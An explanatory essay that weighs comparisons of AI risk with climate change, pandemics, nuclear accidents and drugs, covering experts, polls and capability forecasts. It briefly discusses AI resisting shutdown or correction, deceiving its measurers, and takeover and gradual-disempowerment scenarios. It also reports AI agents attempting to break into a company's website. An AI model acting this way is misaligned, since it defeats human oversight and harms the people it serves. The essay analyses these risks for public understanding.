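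Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are long-standing critics of the race to build superintelligence. They hardly need to compare AI with another danger, since the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states the outcome they expect. It also implies that anyone who builds superintelligence would be to blame, however good their intentions.

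The remedy Yudkowsky and Soares propose also resembles nuclear arms control. They want governments to ban the training of very large models, and MIRI's online resources for the book include a draft treaty. The ban would in effect require monitoring large collections of AI chips, much as inspectors monitor centrifuges for enriching uranium. This would probably be harder than controlling nuclear weapons, because chips have many ordinary uses and companies make large profits from them. Responding to this kind of pessimism, an interviewee in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) said history is evidence against the idea that people will inevitably build any technology that brings profit and power.

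Yudkowsky and Soares's book is very far from Russell's "little bit of fear". Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a dispute among people who all worry about AI. The moderates think cautious language keeps them on speaking terms with universities, companies and governments. Yudkowsky and Soares's side thinks the public is tired of carefully tested phrases and might rise up if somebody put the case plainly. The reviewer notices that each side sincerely believes its message and also happens to think it is the better publicity, though they can't both be right about the publicity, at least for the same audience.

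### Tiger cubs, Chernobyl and thalidomide

In an April 2025 interview with CBS News, Hinton also compared people with AI to somebody with a very cute tiger cub, who should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) also covered the interview. Hinton offered the comparison as the best way to understand the danger "emotionally". It explains better than the asteroid comparison why people are not afraid yet, because the cub is harmless today. But sceptics dispute that AI will become dangerous, whereas everyone knows that tigers do.

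By the summer of 2026 he was comparing AI development to parenthood. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he told a conference in New York that companies were creating new "beings" and ought to raise them to care about people. Nobody would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers, he said, so companies should choose their training texts more carefully. He thought competition would produce beings that are not nice to us, just as competition between warring bands once made our ancestors vicious towards outsiders. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that the companies are creating interactive fiction, trained to predict the language of actual beings. Lichtenberg concludes that much of the urgency disappears if Marcus is right, but that doesn't follow, because nobody considered the boat-racing program a being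 and it still pursued the wrong objective very competently. Marcus's view would instead weaken the proposed remedy, since it makes little sense to raise a piece of fiction as one would a child.

In November 2026 Hinton compared AI incidents to nuclear accidents. That summer, AI agents developed by OpenAI had made a coordinated attempt to break into the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He likened the attempt to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, and predicted "a Chernobyl" by the end of 2027, according to Infobae's *Quizás nos hubiera convenido no haberla desarrollado nunca* (2026). He had in mind an attack on the electricity supply that causes a huge blackout, or a failure that shuts down the financial system for a week. Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* adds that the comparison was about the scale of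 the crisis.

Hinton said that people could recover from such a disaster and that it might finally make world leaders pay attention. He apparently expects governments to wait for a disaster before acting, which is a gloomier view of politics than Russell's hope that a little fear would bring action before anything terrible happened. People could also draw the wrong lesson from a recoverable disaster, that AI accidents are bad but survivable.

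AI companies also have reason to fear that a disaster could damage AI's reputation for years, as the 1986 Chernobyl accident did to nuclear power. UNIAN's *На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль* ("Our own Chernobyl awaits us") cites a report by the news site Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for a first AI catastrophe that would lead governments to impose tough restrictions.

Hinton compared the way companies release AI to the sale in the 1950s of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children (24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, "The godfather of modern AI"). He wants a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would require strong statistical evidence that a new model does more good than harm before a company could release it. He also supports a plan for compulsory testing from Finland's president, backed by 32 other countries. The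 remedy for AI risk is now much clearer to him than it was in 2023, so his contrast with climate change is weaker on that point.

Drug trials work because researchers can give a drug to thousands of people and count the injuries. Researchers could use the same method to measure how often a model gives dangerous medical advice or helps somebody break into a computer, but not how often a superintelligence would take over, because they couldn't run another trial after a takeover.

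Journalists like to call Hinton the Oppenheimer of AI, after the physicist who led the making of the atomic bomb. He rejects this comparison, saying that thousands of other scientists worked on neural networks.

### Speed, blame and remedy

| Comparison | Onset | Visibility of the danger | Who causes it | Implied remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Decades | Hard to see day to day, but measurable | Almost everyone, fossil fuel companies most of all | Stop burning carbon |
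| Pandemic | Weeks or months | Hidden until people fall ill | Nature, or a laboratory | Prepare institutions in advance |
| Nuclear war | Minutes or hours | The weapons are known, the moment of use is not | A few governments | Treaties and restraint |
| Asteroid | Sudden, after a long warning | Clear to astronomers | Nobody | Deflect it |
| Tiger cub | As long as it takes to grow | The cub looks harmless | Whoever keeps it | Be sure that it is safe, or give it up |
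| Chernobyl | Sudden, perhaps after smaller accidents | Smaller accidents give a warning | Designers, operators and governments | Strict rules, probably after the disaster |
| Thalidomide | Months after the drug goes on sale | Hidden until the injuries appear | Manufacturers, and states that let them sell | Proof of safety before sale |

The comparisons differ most in who is to blame. Nobody is at fault for an asteroid, but a manufacturer can be held responsible for a drug like thalidomide. Americans seem to think mostly of human culprits. In September 2026, 52 percent told pollsters that they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own (Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Comparisons with weapons and drugs fit the majority's worry better than comparisons with tigers and asteroids do,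 though the public may be worrying about the wrong thing.

### People who think these are the wrong comparisons

Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the pandemic comparison ranks the dangers in the wrong order. In September 2026, he told Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, that it was "no contest": he worried more about a virus escaping from the laboratory and killing millions than about an AI doing so. He thought such an AI was still "very far away".

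Viruses have already killed millions of people and AI has not, so the historical record supports Etzioni. But the two dangers overlap, since one of the main short-term fears about AI is that it will help unskilled people make viruses. The record is also weak evidence about a machine that would be new. His argument depends mainly on his "very far away" claim, which an increasing number of his colleagues no longer believe.

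James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, gave Broad and Metz a psychological explanation. People tolerate risks they are used to and fear new ones, which is why they worry about aeroplanes and not about cars. AI is new, poorly understood and outside our control. This may well explain why people fear AI, but it can't establish whether they are wrong to. That requires examining the risk itself, as people did with aeroplanes, which turned out to be safe.

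The same article tries to put AI in perspective by listing other dangers. NASA puts the chance that an asteroid will endanger human existence this century at essentially zero, so Tegmark chose the asteroid example for its clarity. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic at one in 30 over a hundred years. Broad and Metz present this as low, but it is about 0.03 percent a year, more than 30,000 times the extinction risk Russell would tolerate.

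Zack Korman, the founder of an AI security company, was at Oxford when many of these fears took shape there. He complains that too many thinkers fit every event into a story they have told for more than a decade. His suspicion is reasonable, because if they take every new model as confirmation, they aren't testing the story. But people who predicted something early deserve some credit if it starts to happen.

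In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor liken AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people and organisations slowly learned to use them. They consider AI important but think people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. They would rather make society more resilient than keep the technology in a few hands, as a nuclear-style treaty might. Their argument depends on adoption staying slow, so electricity will be a poor guide if AI systems begin to do most of the work of developing and introducing better ones.

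### Do the warnings serve the industry?

Some critics suspect that the comparisons are advertising, because a product that might end the world sounds very impressive. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have argued since 2023 that talk of all-powerful machines is a kind of hype, and that the harm comes from the people and companies that use these systems. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* described the 2023 sentence as possibly "more of the same hype". Many of the same critics also say that the warnings distract from present harms. This is a separate criticism, because a company could gain from a warning that distracts nobody.

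The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024), in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, found that among the current heads of the largest technology firms, only Elon Musk had plainly called AI an existential risk. If fear of extinction helped the industry, most of them should be spreading it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, compared AI to a microwave oven. Even Sam Altman of OpenAI became more optimistic as his company grew. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in 2023 he said he didn't think we would all go extinct.

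This is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but it doesn't clear every company. A reader replied to Lovely that Altman's record is what one would expect from someone who talked up the risk to attract money and support, then dropped the subject when safety got in the way of profit. Lovely accepted that OpenAI had probably gained the most from the hype. Altman may also have meant what he said both times.

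Critics give two conflicting accounts of what AI companies stand to gain from warnings about AI. One is that warnings lead to expensive rules, which big companies can afford and new ones can't. The other is that warnings about the distant future delay rules for today. When California considered a binding AI safety bill in 2024, Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it, which fits the second account better than the first.

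Neither answer explains why people outside the companies would join in. Commenters on *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics* pointed out that most signatories of the 2023 statement were academics. Lovely cites Bengio as an expert with special insight and no vested interest. Pixel Envy's *A.I. Developers Say Their Product Creates a ‘Risk of Extinction’* makes the same distinction among the signatories, expressing trust in the researchers and doubt about the executives.

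Academics are not always independent, though. Tegmark says that most AI researchers get money from big technology companies, either directly or through foundations funded by technology fortunes. He writes that a cynic might use this to explain why so many of them deny the danger, but he believes there are also more innocent reasons, such as cognitive biases. Bender and Gebru's side could use the same funding to explain why others warn of the danger, so it does little to explain either opinion.

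Hinton is one of the hardest people to apply the charge to, since he left Google and now attacks its competitors. In November 2026 he said that Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg understand the risks but would rather have the money (NDTV Profit's *'Godfather Of AI' Accuses Altman, Musk And Zuckerberg Of Ignoring Risks*). Leaving Google was a smaller sacrifice than people often suppose. He told Zhao he had always planned to retire at 75 and only timed his exit so that he could speak freely. None of this shows whether he is right about the danger, because people without a financial interest can still be mistaken.

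### Does it matter who gives the warning?

AI executives are poorly placed to deliver a warning. A Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026 found that only 3 percent of Americans trust the leaders of AI companies a lot, while 45 percent don't trust them at all. In total, 74 percent have little or no trust in them. But nearly as many people in the same poll were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so distrust has evidently not stopped people from worrying. It may even add to the worry, since a dangerous technology is more frightening in the hands of people you don't trust.

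Fame and seniority don't guarantee attention either. That same month, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning in a post that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the post drew more than 100 million views within days. A very similar 2024 post by Jan Leike, a much more senior researcher, on leaving OpenAI drew 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million views in two days.

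Lichtenberg thinks the timing made the difference. By September most Americans opposed the rapid building of data centres, so Coxon had an audience already annoyed with the industry. Coxon's colleagues also backed the claim in public, which earlier leavers couldn't count on. Luck may have played a part too. Once a post is visible enough, people take it more seriously because they keep seeing it, whether or not it is true. Some of those 100 million views may also have come from people who laughed at the post.

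An experiment can separate the effect of who delivers a message from the effect of when they deliver it. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups each read a short text from either a scientist or a journalist saying that AI was either good or bad for the environment. The fifth group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

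The content of the text strongly affected the rating. Bad news lowered it by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. Good news raised it by 20 or 21 points, again with almost no difference between the two messengers. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, but the messenger clearly affected only one, how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it. With so many outcomes, that result could easily be chance.

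The experiment was about electricity and emissions, which people may feel less strongly about than extinction. Its two messengers were also fairly similar, since the journalist was passing on scientists' findings and neither had anything to sell. No participant read a warning from the head of an AI company. Readers might dismiss such a warning as advertising, as Bender and Gebru would, or find it more convincing than a professor's, because companies don't usually say that their own products could kill their customers.

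## How far is AI risk like climate change?

AI risk resembles climate change more in its politics than in its science. In both cases, companies and governments have much the same reasons to continue despite the risk. But climate scientists can measure what causes the warming and largely agree about it, whereas AI researchers have no such measurement and disagree widely about how likely a disaster is. How well the comparison fits also depends on which AI danger a speaker means, since some would build up over years and others might come suddenly.

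### Who gains and who pays

A made-up example shows why countries keep burning fossil fuels. Suppose ten countries each gain 10 from burning them, and each country's emissions do 30 in damage, spread evenly across all ten. A country that burns its fuel gains 10 and suffers only 3 of the damage it causes, so burning leaves it 7 better off whatever the others do. If all ten burn their fuel for this reason, each gains 10 and suffers 30. They would all be better off if they stopped together, but each would rather the others stop first.

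An AI company is in a similar position if it expects its rivals to build powerful systems anyway. If it stopped, it would give up its own profits and hardly lower the overall risk, which is roughly what the unnamed executive told Russell. Governments have the same problem. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development in 2026, China rejected the idea, according to a headline Shapira lists in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

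The example doesn't apply to extinction. A rich country can avoid much of the damage its emissions do to other countries, but a superintelligence that killed everyone would kill the company's owners too. If all the companies were sure of that outcome, they could easily agree to stop, because none would gain by cheating. The race goes on partly because they aren't sure, and each may hope to be more careful than its rivals. Better evidence could therefore change more minds in the AI industry than it did in the oil industry, where executives could accept the science and still profit from ignoring it. Milder AI harms, such as lost jobs, are closer to the climate case, because the people who lose their jobs seldom own the machines.

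Delay removes options in both cases. Much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries, so each year's emissions reduce how much more can be emitted before warming passes any given limit. With AI, once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall the copies, and the same would be true if the weights were stolen. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that if an American company soon trained an AI able to replace human AI researchers, China could probably steal the recipe for it, and maybe the weights as well (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). A business that has dismissed staff and replaced them with an AI system also can't easily switch that system off.

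Both industries also spend money on politics. OpenAI's Greg Brockman was a donor to Leading the Future, a fund that backs candidates friendly to AI companies, though according to Shapira's list he backed out of giving it a second $25 million. Several large AI companies have promised at the White House to police themselves, which costs them less than complying with a law would. But it is hard to think of an oil executive who has put the chance of catastrophe from the industry's product at 25 percent and asked everyone to slow down, as Amodei has. Fossil fuel companies mostly delayed action by casting doubt on the danger, whereas some AI companies admit the danger and say they can't stop alone.

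### What the experts can measure

Nobody has to guess how much carbon dioxide is in the air. The chemist Charles Keeling began measuring it on a Hawaiian volcano in 1958, and the concentration has since risen from about 315 parts per million to more than 420. Before industrialisation it was about 280. Physicists have known since the nineteenth century that the gas traps heat, and they can write its approximate long-run effect in one line:

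eventual warming = S × log₂(C ÷ 280)

Here C is the concentration and S is the warming from each doubling of it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimates that S is about 3°C and probably between 2.5°C and 4°C. A concentration of 420 is one and a half times the old level, or 0.58 of a doubling, so the formula gives nearly 1.8°C of eventual warming from carbon dioxide alone.

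AI researchers can measure how much computing power was used to train a model, or how long a task the model can complete. But there is no accepted formula for calculating the probability of losing control of AI from either measurement.

Surveys of experts also differ between the two fields. In 2016, John Cook and colleagues reviewed several studies and found that 90 to 100 percent of publishing climate scientists agreed that people were causing recent warming. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median chance they gave of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, was 5 percent. Some respondents were instead asked only about such outcomes resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10 percent. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so many of these figures were probably rough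 impressions.

The contrast is a little unfair to the AI researchers, because they were predicting something that had not happened yet, while the climate scientists were explaining warming that had. Climate scientists also disagree about the future, for example about when the Atlantic current that warms Europe might collapse, but physics limits how far they can disagree in a way that has no equivalent for AI researchers.

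Governments set up the IPCC in 1988, and their representatives approve its main summaries line by line. The panel gives ordinary words fixed meanings. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66 percent and "very likely" at least 90 percent, so readers can follow one claim through the years. In 2001 the IPCC thought it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007, and by 2021 it called human influence on the climate "unequivocal".

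The nearest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a summit in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries nominate advisers. Its writers have the final word on the content, so governments can't weaken its wording, but they haven't agreed to it either. The first full edition, published in January 2025, mostly described a disagreement about loss of control. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The writers did agree that the AI systems of the time weren't capable enough to cause it.

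That is an honest way to write about a divided field, but it gives a politician much less to act on than "unequivocal" does. The evidence on AI also goes out of date faster. The IPCC takes five to seven years to produce a full assessment, whereas Bengio's team published two interim updates in late 2025 because a yearly report was too slow.

AI experts agree more about conditional claims. In The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*, Fazl Barez, who works on AI safety at Oxford, said that hardly any experts deny AI could be humanity's last technology if nobody works out how to make it safe. He called the timing and likelihood of that outcome an open question. His claim about expert agreement is probably too strong, since many experts think the worry is misplaced. Agreement on a conditional claim is also of limited use to the public, because it leaves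 open whether the condition will hold.

Secrecy makes agreement harder still. Anyone can download temperature records and check them, but much of the best evidence about advanced AI belongs to AI companies. In autumn 2026, four researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. They attributed most of the increase to help from AI. Mother Jones reports in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. Critics also questioned how well METR can check a company whose cooperation it needs.

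Mother Jones describes the people most alarmed about AI as a small world and notes that two of the most prominent, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Paul Christiano of OpenAI's board, are married to each other. People in a small circle may reach the same view independently or pick it up from one another, so counting alarmed experts can overstate the number of separate judgements.

### Resistance, benefits and remedies

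Climate change can surprise people, and warming sometimes feeds on itself, as when melting ice exposes darker water that absorbs more heat. But the climate has no aims, so it won't try to deceive the people measuring it. An advanced AI might have reasons to deceive them. Russell argues that almost any objective gives a machine a reason to stay switched on, which is one case of what philosophers call instrumental convergence. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives acquiring resources as another. A machine with a harmless goal might therefore resist correction.

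If AI becomes capable enough to resist people, acting late would be much worse for AI than for the climate, because people could lose the ability to act at all. This is the most important difference between the two dangers, but it also has the weakest evidence, because nobody has yet seen a machine that could resist people in this way for long.

The work that creates AI's risk also produces large benefits. Burning coal brought large benefits too, heating homes and running factories for two centuries, but solar panels and wind turbines can supply much of the same energy without the carbon dioxide. AI's benefits may be harder to separate from its risk, because a machine able to cure diseases that human scientists can't would need abilities that might also make it hard to control. Narrower programs, such as a system that only predicts the shapes of proteins, could provide some of the benefits.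 It is unclear how much they could provide, and the companies are betting that general systems will provide more.

Hinton's remark that it is easy to say what to do about the climate still partly holds. Climate scientists can say roughly when the job will be finished, because temperatures should more or less stop rising once people add no more carbon dioxide to the air than they remove. There is no agreed equivalent for AI, but the first step is no harder to state than "stop burning carbon". Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. Christiano wants a pause in improving the most advanced AI until security and safety research are ready, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. However, nobody has a test for readiness that a government could use to decide when to let companies start again.

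### Is the danger slow-moving?

People usually picture an AI catastrophe as a single event in which a machine seizes control. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that an existential catastrophe is by its nature one decisive moment. On this view, AI risk is a poor match for climate change because the harm would come all at once.

Kasirzadeh proposes an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis. It holds that a series of smaller disruptions could gradually weaken society until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this directly to greenhouse gases. Each emission seems minor, but together they can change the climate irreversibly. (The same passage makes a similar comparison with the steady build-up of nuclear weapons.)

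A thought experiment set in 2040 illustrates the idea. The news contains so much fake material that people can hardly hold a rational public debate. Criminals have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids, surveillance has worn away trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A country might survive any one of these problems, but economic, political and military systems depend on each other, so trouble can spread between them. A society weakened by all of these problems might not survive a shock that a healthier one would absorb.

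Even here, only the build-up is slow. The collapse could be sudden, and a government watching for gradual decline might not see it coming. Climate scientists also worry about tipping points, but they can study how ice sheets melted in the past. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds for AI lie. Most elements of the 2040 story already exist in mild form, which makes it easier to believe than a robot uprising. But nobody has shown that they would together cause an irreversible collapse, and societies have recovered from plagues and world wars.

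Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow danger that doesn't need a collapse. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. If AI systems gradually take over these roles, people lose the means to make institutions respond to what they want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without any single great advance in AI and without hostile machines, because institutions that rely more on AI do better than those that don't. People might be unable to recover their influence, which would count as an existential catastrophe.

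This argument fits the climate comparison very well, because no one person causes the harm, every step seems reasonable, and conditions today look fine. It also resembles the slow catastrophe that Russell described to NDTV, in which people hand over so much work to machines that they forget how to do it. But Russell's main remedy, machines that defer to human preferences, would not be enough, because a company could replace its whole workforce with machines that did exactly what the company wanted.

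Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination, comprehensive regulation and much more research. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread use of AI, through lost jobs, to people who can't afford the basic means of survival. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in that path, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. These measures are more like building sea walls against climate change than cutting emissions.

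*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both gradual accounts for assuming that AI goes on improving without interruption while people lose their power. This assumption is a weakness because advanced AI depends on chip factories, power stations and a great deal of investment, and a society that was falling apart might not keep these going. Voters who had lost their jobs might also rebel while they still had votes. Gradual dangers give people time to react, so Kulveit and colleagues need to explain why people wouldn't use it. The record on climate change suggests an explanation, since people have had decades of warning and still burn a great deal of coal.

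Kasirzadeh hopes the accumulative hypothesis can reconcile people who worry about extinction with those who worry about present harms such as biased algorithms and surveillance. The hypothesis treats present harms as possible first steps towards extinction, which gives both groups a reason to support some of the same rules. Some critics may still object that bias and surveillance deserve attention even if they never lead to anything worse.

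### Is it still far off?

In 2021 Russell expected general-purpose AI within our lifetimes or those of our children. Much of the evidence people now cite for earlier dates comes from METR. Its researchers measure or estimate how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then find an AI model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

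*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours, and another year at that pace would take them to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Growth was slower from 2019 to 2025, when the time horizon doubled around every seven months, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year (METR, 2026).

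The concentration of carbon dioxide rises by about 0.6 percent a year, a rate at which it would take more than a century to double. The planet warms by roughly a quarter of a degree per decade. The atmosphere therefore changes little if a government takes three years to pass a climate law. At METR's latest pace, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would double ten times in three years, multiplying it by 1,024. That pace may not hold for so long, but a law written for one year's models may not suit the next year's.

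These numbers measure ability, not danger, and ability is hard to measure. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single point on it, though METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time too.

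Equal multiples needn't mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was therefore less impressive than it looked. Above half an hour, equal multiples of time add roughly equal difficulty, so the finding is not a strong reason to dismiss the recent growth.

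The more serious doubt is whether tasks with checkable answers resemble real work. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can manage in practice are far shorter than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

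The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) support the first half of Naam's argument. In October the company's agents succeeded at an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their horizon on real work was probably under four hours, far below 27. But in March they had succeeded at only 23 percent of such tasks. The October agents succeeded at 35 percent of tasks lasting four to eight hours, a higher rate than the March agents had achieved on tasks half as long. Even by this harder measure, the length of task the agents could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months.

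Forecasters interpret this evidence very differently, partly because they are predicting the dates of different events. Lifland and colleagues forecast when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI, and when AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks. Christiano's estimate is for a superintelligence strong enough to overthrow a government. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated the question with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in Patel's (2026) episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave his view in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

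| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
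| Erdil | Rapid self-improvement gives AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The AI Futures and Christiano forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a feedback loop in which AI systems find better ways to use a company's fixed stock of chips, which yields better AI systems, which find still better ways. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that this loop leads to a huge and sudden advance within a few years. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to put the chance above 10 to 20 percent over the next three years. If Erdil is right, progress will depend more on building chips and gathering data, which takes time.

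The shorter forecasts deserve some suspicion because they have changed so much. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published a scenario in which superintelligence arrived in 2027. That December it moved its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034, The Independent reports, and Kokotajlo said that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Eleven months later the forecast was close to 2027 again. Lifland and colleagues say the biggest single reason was METR's redacted report on Anthropic. Even their fastest earlier forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would speed up progress so much by November 2026. The world may have changed faster than they expected, but such a large surprise is also a reason to check the new measurement.

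Estimates of how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet have been far steadier. In 1979, a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would cause between 1.5°C and 4.5°C of warming. The IPCC's 2021 range was narrower but had nearly the same midpoint.

Still, the spread of AI forecasts doesn't justify treating the danger as remote. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that society needs a workable plan either way. Erdil's date of 2040 is ten years before 2050, when many governments have promised to have stopped adding carbon dioxide to the air. A listener who takes "like climate change" to mean "towards the end of the century" will have the wrong date, according to almost any current forecast.

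### Climate change as a selling point

Even an accurate comparison with climate change can be unpersuasive. One reader of the 2023 extinction statement expected a climate comparison to draw attacks from both left and right. It could also make AI as partisan a subject as climate change has become, especially in the United States. Voters had not yet divided by party over AI nearly as much, and some people who want action on AI would rather not encourage them to. Some people in the technology industry also dislike being associated with environmentalists.

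The other complaint is that the comparison understates the danger of AI. Many people who study existential risk don't think climate change is likely to end humanity. Ord put the existential risk over a century at about one in 1,000 from climate change and one in ten from AI. By his estimates, the risk from AI is about a hundred times greater.

Russell avoided part of this difficulty by comparing fears rather than dangers. A person can be mildly afraid of two things even if one is a hundred times more likely than the other. But a short radio remark leaves little room for that distinction, and many listeners will have heard only that AI is like climate change.

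Some people prefer to compare AI with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. This comparison fits better in some ways. In both fields, experts create the hazard on purpose in a laboratory, they promise benefits to everyone, and an accident could spread far beyond the people who took the risk. But gain-of-function research is less familiar than climate change, and since COVID-19 it has been a partisan subject in the United States too.

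## Do people fear AI more than climate change, and why?

Comparing AI to climate change makes AI sound more frightening only to people who fear climate change more than AI. Most polls that cover both show more fear of climate change, but the gap ranges from very wide to almost nothing. In one 2026 American survey, respondents feared some harms from AI more than climate change.

### How the question changes the answer

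The polling firm GlobeScan found one of the widest gaps in its 2023 international survey, in which 64 percent of people called climate change a very serious problem and 26 percent said the same of AI. A question about "problems" prompts people to think of what is already going wrong, and in 2023 most had heard of many more floods than AI disasters.

Questions about extinction gave different results. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how concerned they were that various things would end the human race. Fifty-two percent were at least somewhat concerned about climate change, and 46 percent about AI. Nuclear weapons and world war ranked highest, at 66 percent each.

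But YouGov also asked people that year to pick the most likely causes of extinction from a list, choosing up to three. Climate change got 38 percent and AI got 17, according to Rethink Priorities (2024). When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the single most likely cause, an estimated 4 percent chose AI and 42 percent chose nuclear war. The share of Americans who feared extinction from AI was therefore 46, 17 or 4 percent, depending on the question.

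These answers are consistent with each other. Someone who thinks that nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and AI could each end humanity can express concern about all four, but has to leave one out when choosing three. Rating questions show how many people worry about a danger, and choosing questions show how it compares with the others. Concern about AI appears much higher in rating questions.

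Rating questions probably also exaggerate the worry a little. Before naming any causes, YouGov asked about the end of the human race, and 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned. More people, 46 percent, worried about AI ending it, which is inconsistent because extinction by AI is one form of extinction. Naming a cause apparently makes the danger easier to imagine. Alarming wording earlier in the questionnaire seems to have mattered little. A few days before, YouGov had asked 20,810 people the AI question just after one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and the result was also 46 percent.

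Pollsters also influence the result by choosing which threats to list. RAND's *U.S. Adults’ Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* covers AI alongside asteroids, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes, and people who take such a survey are reminded of AI by the list. When Rethink Priorities asked people in Britain to name dangers without a list, far more named climate change than AI.

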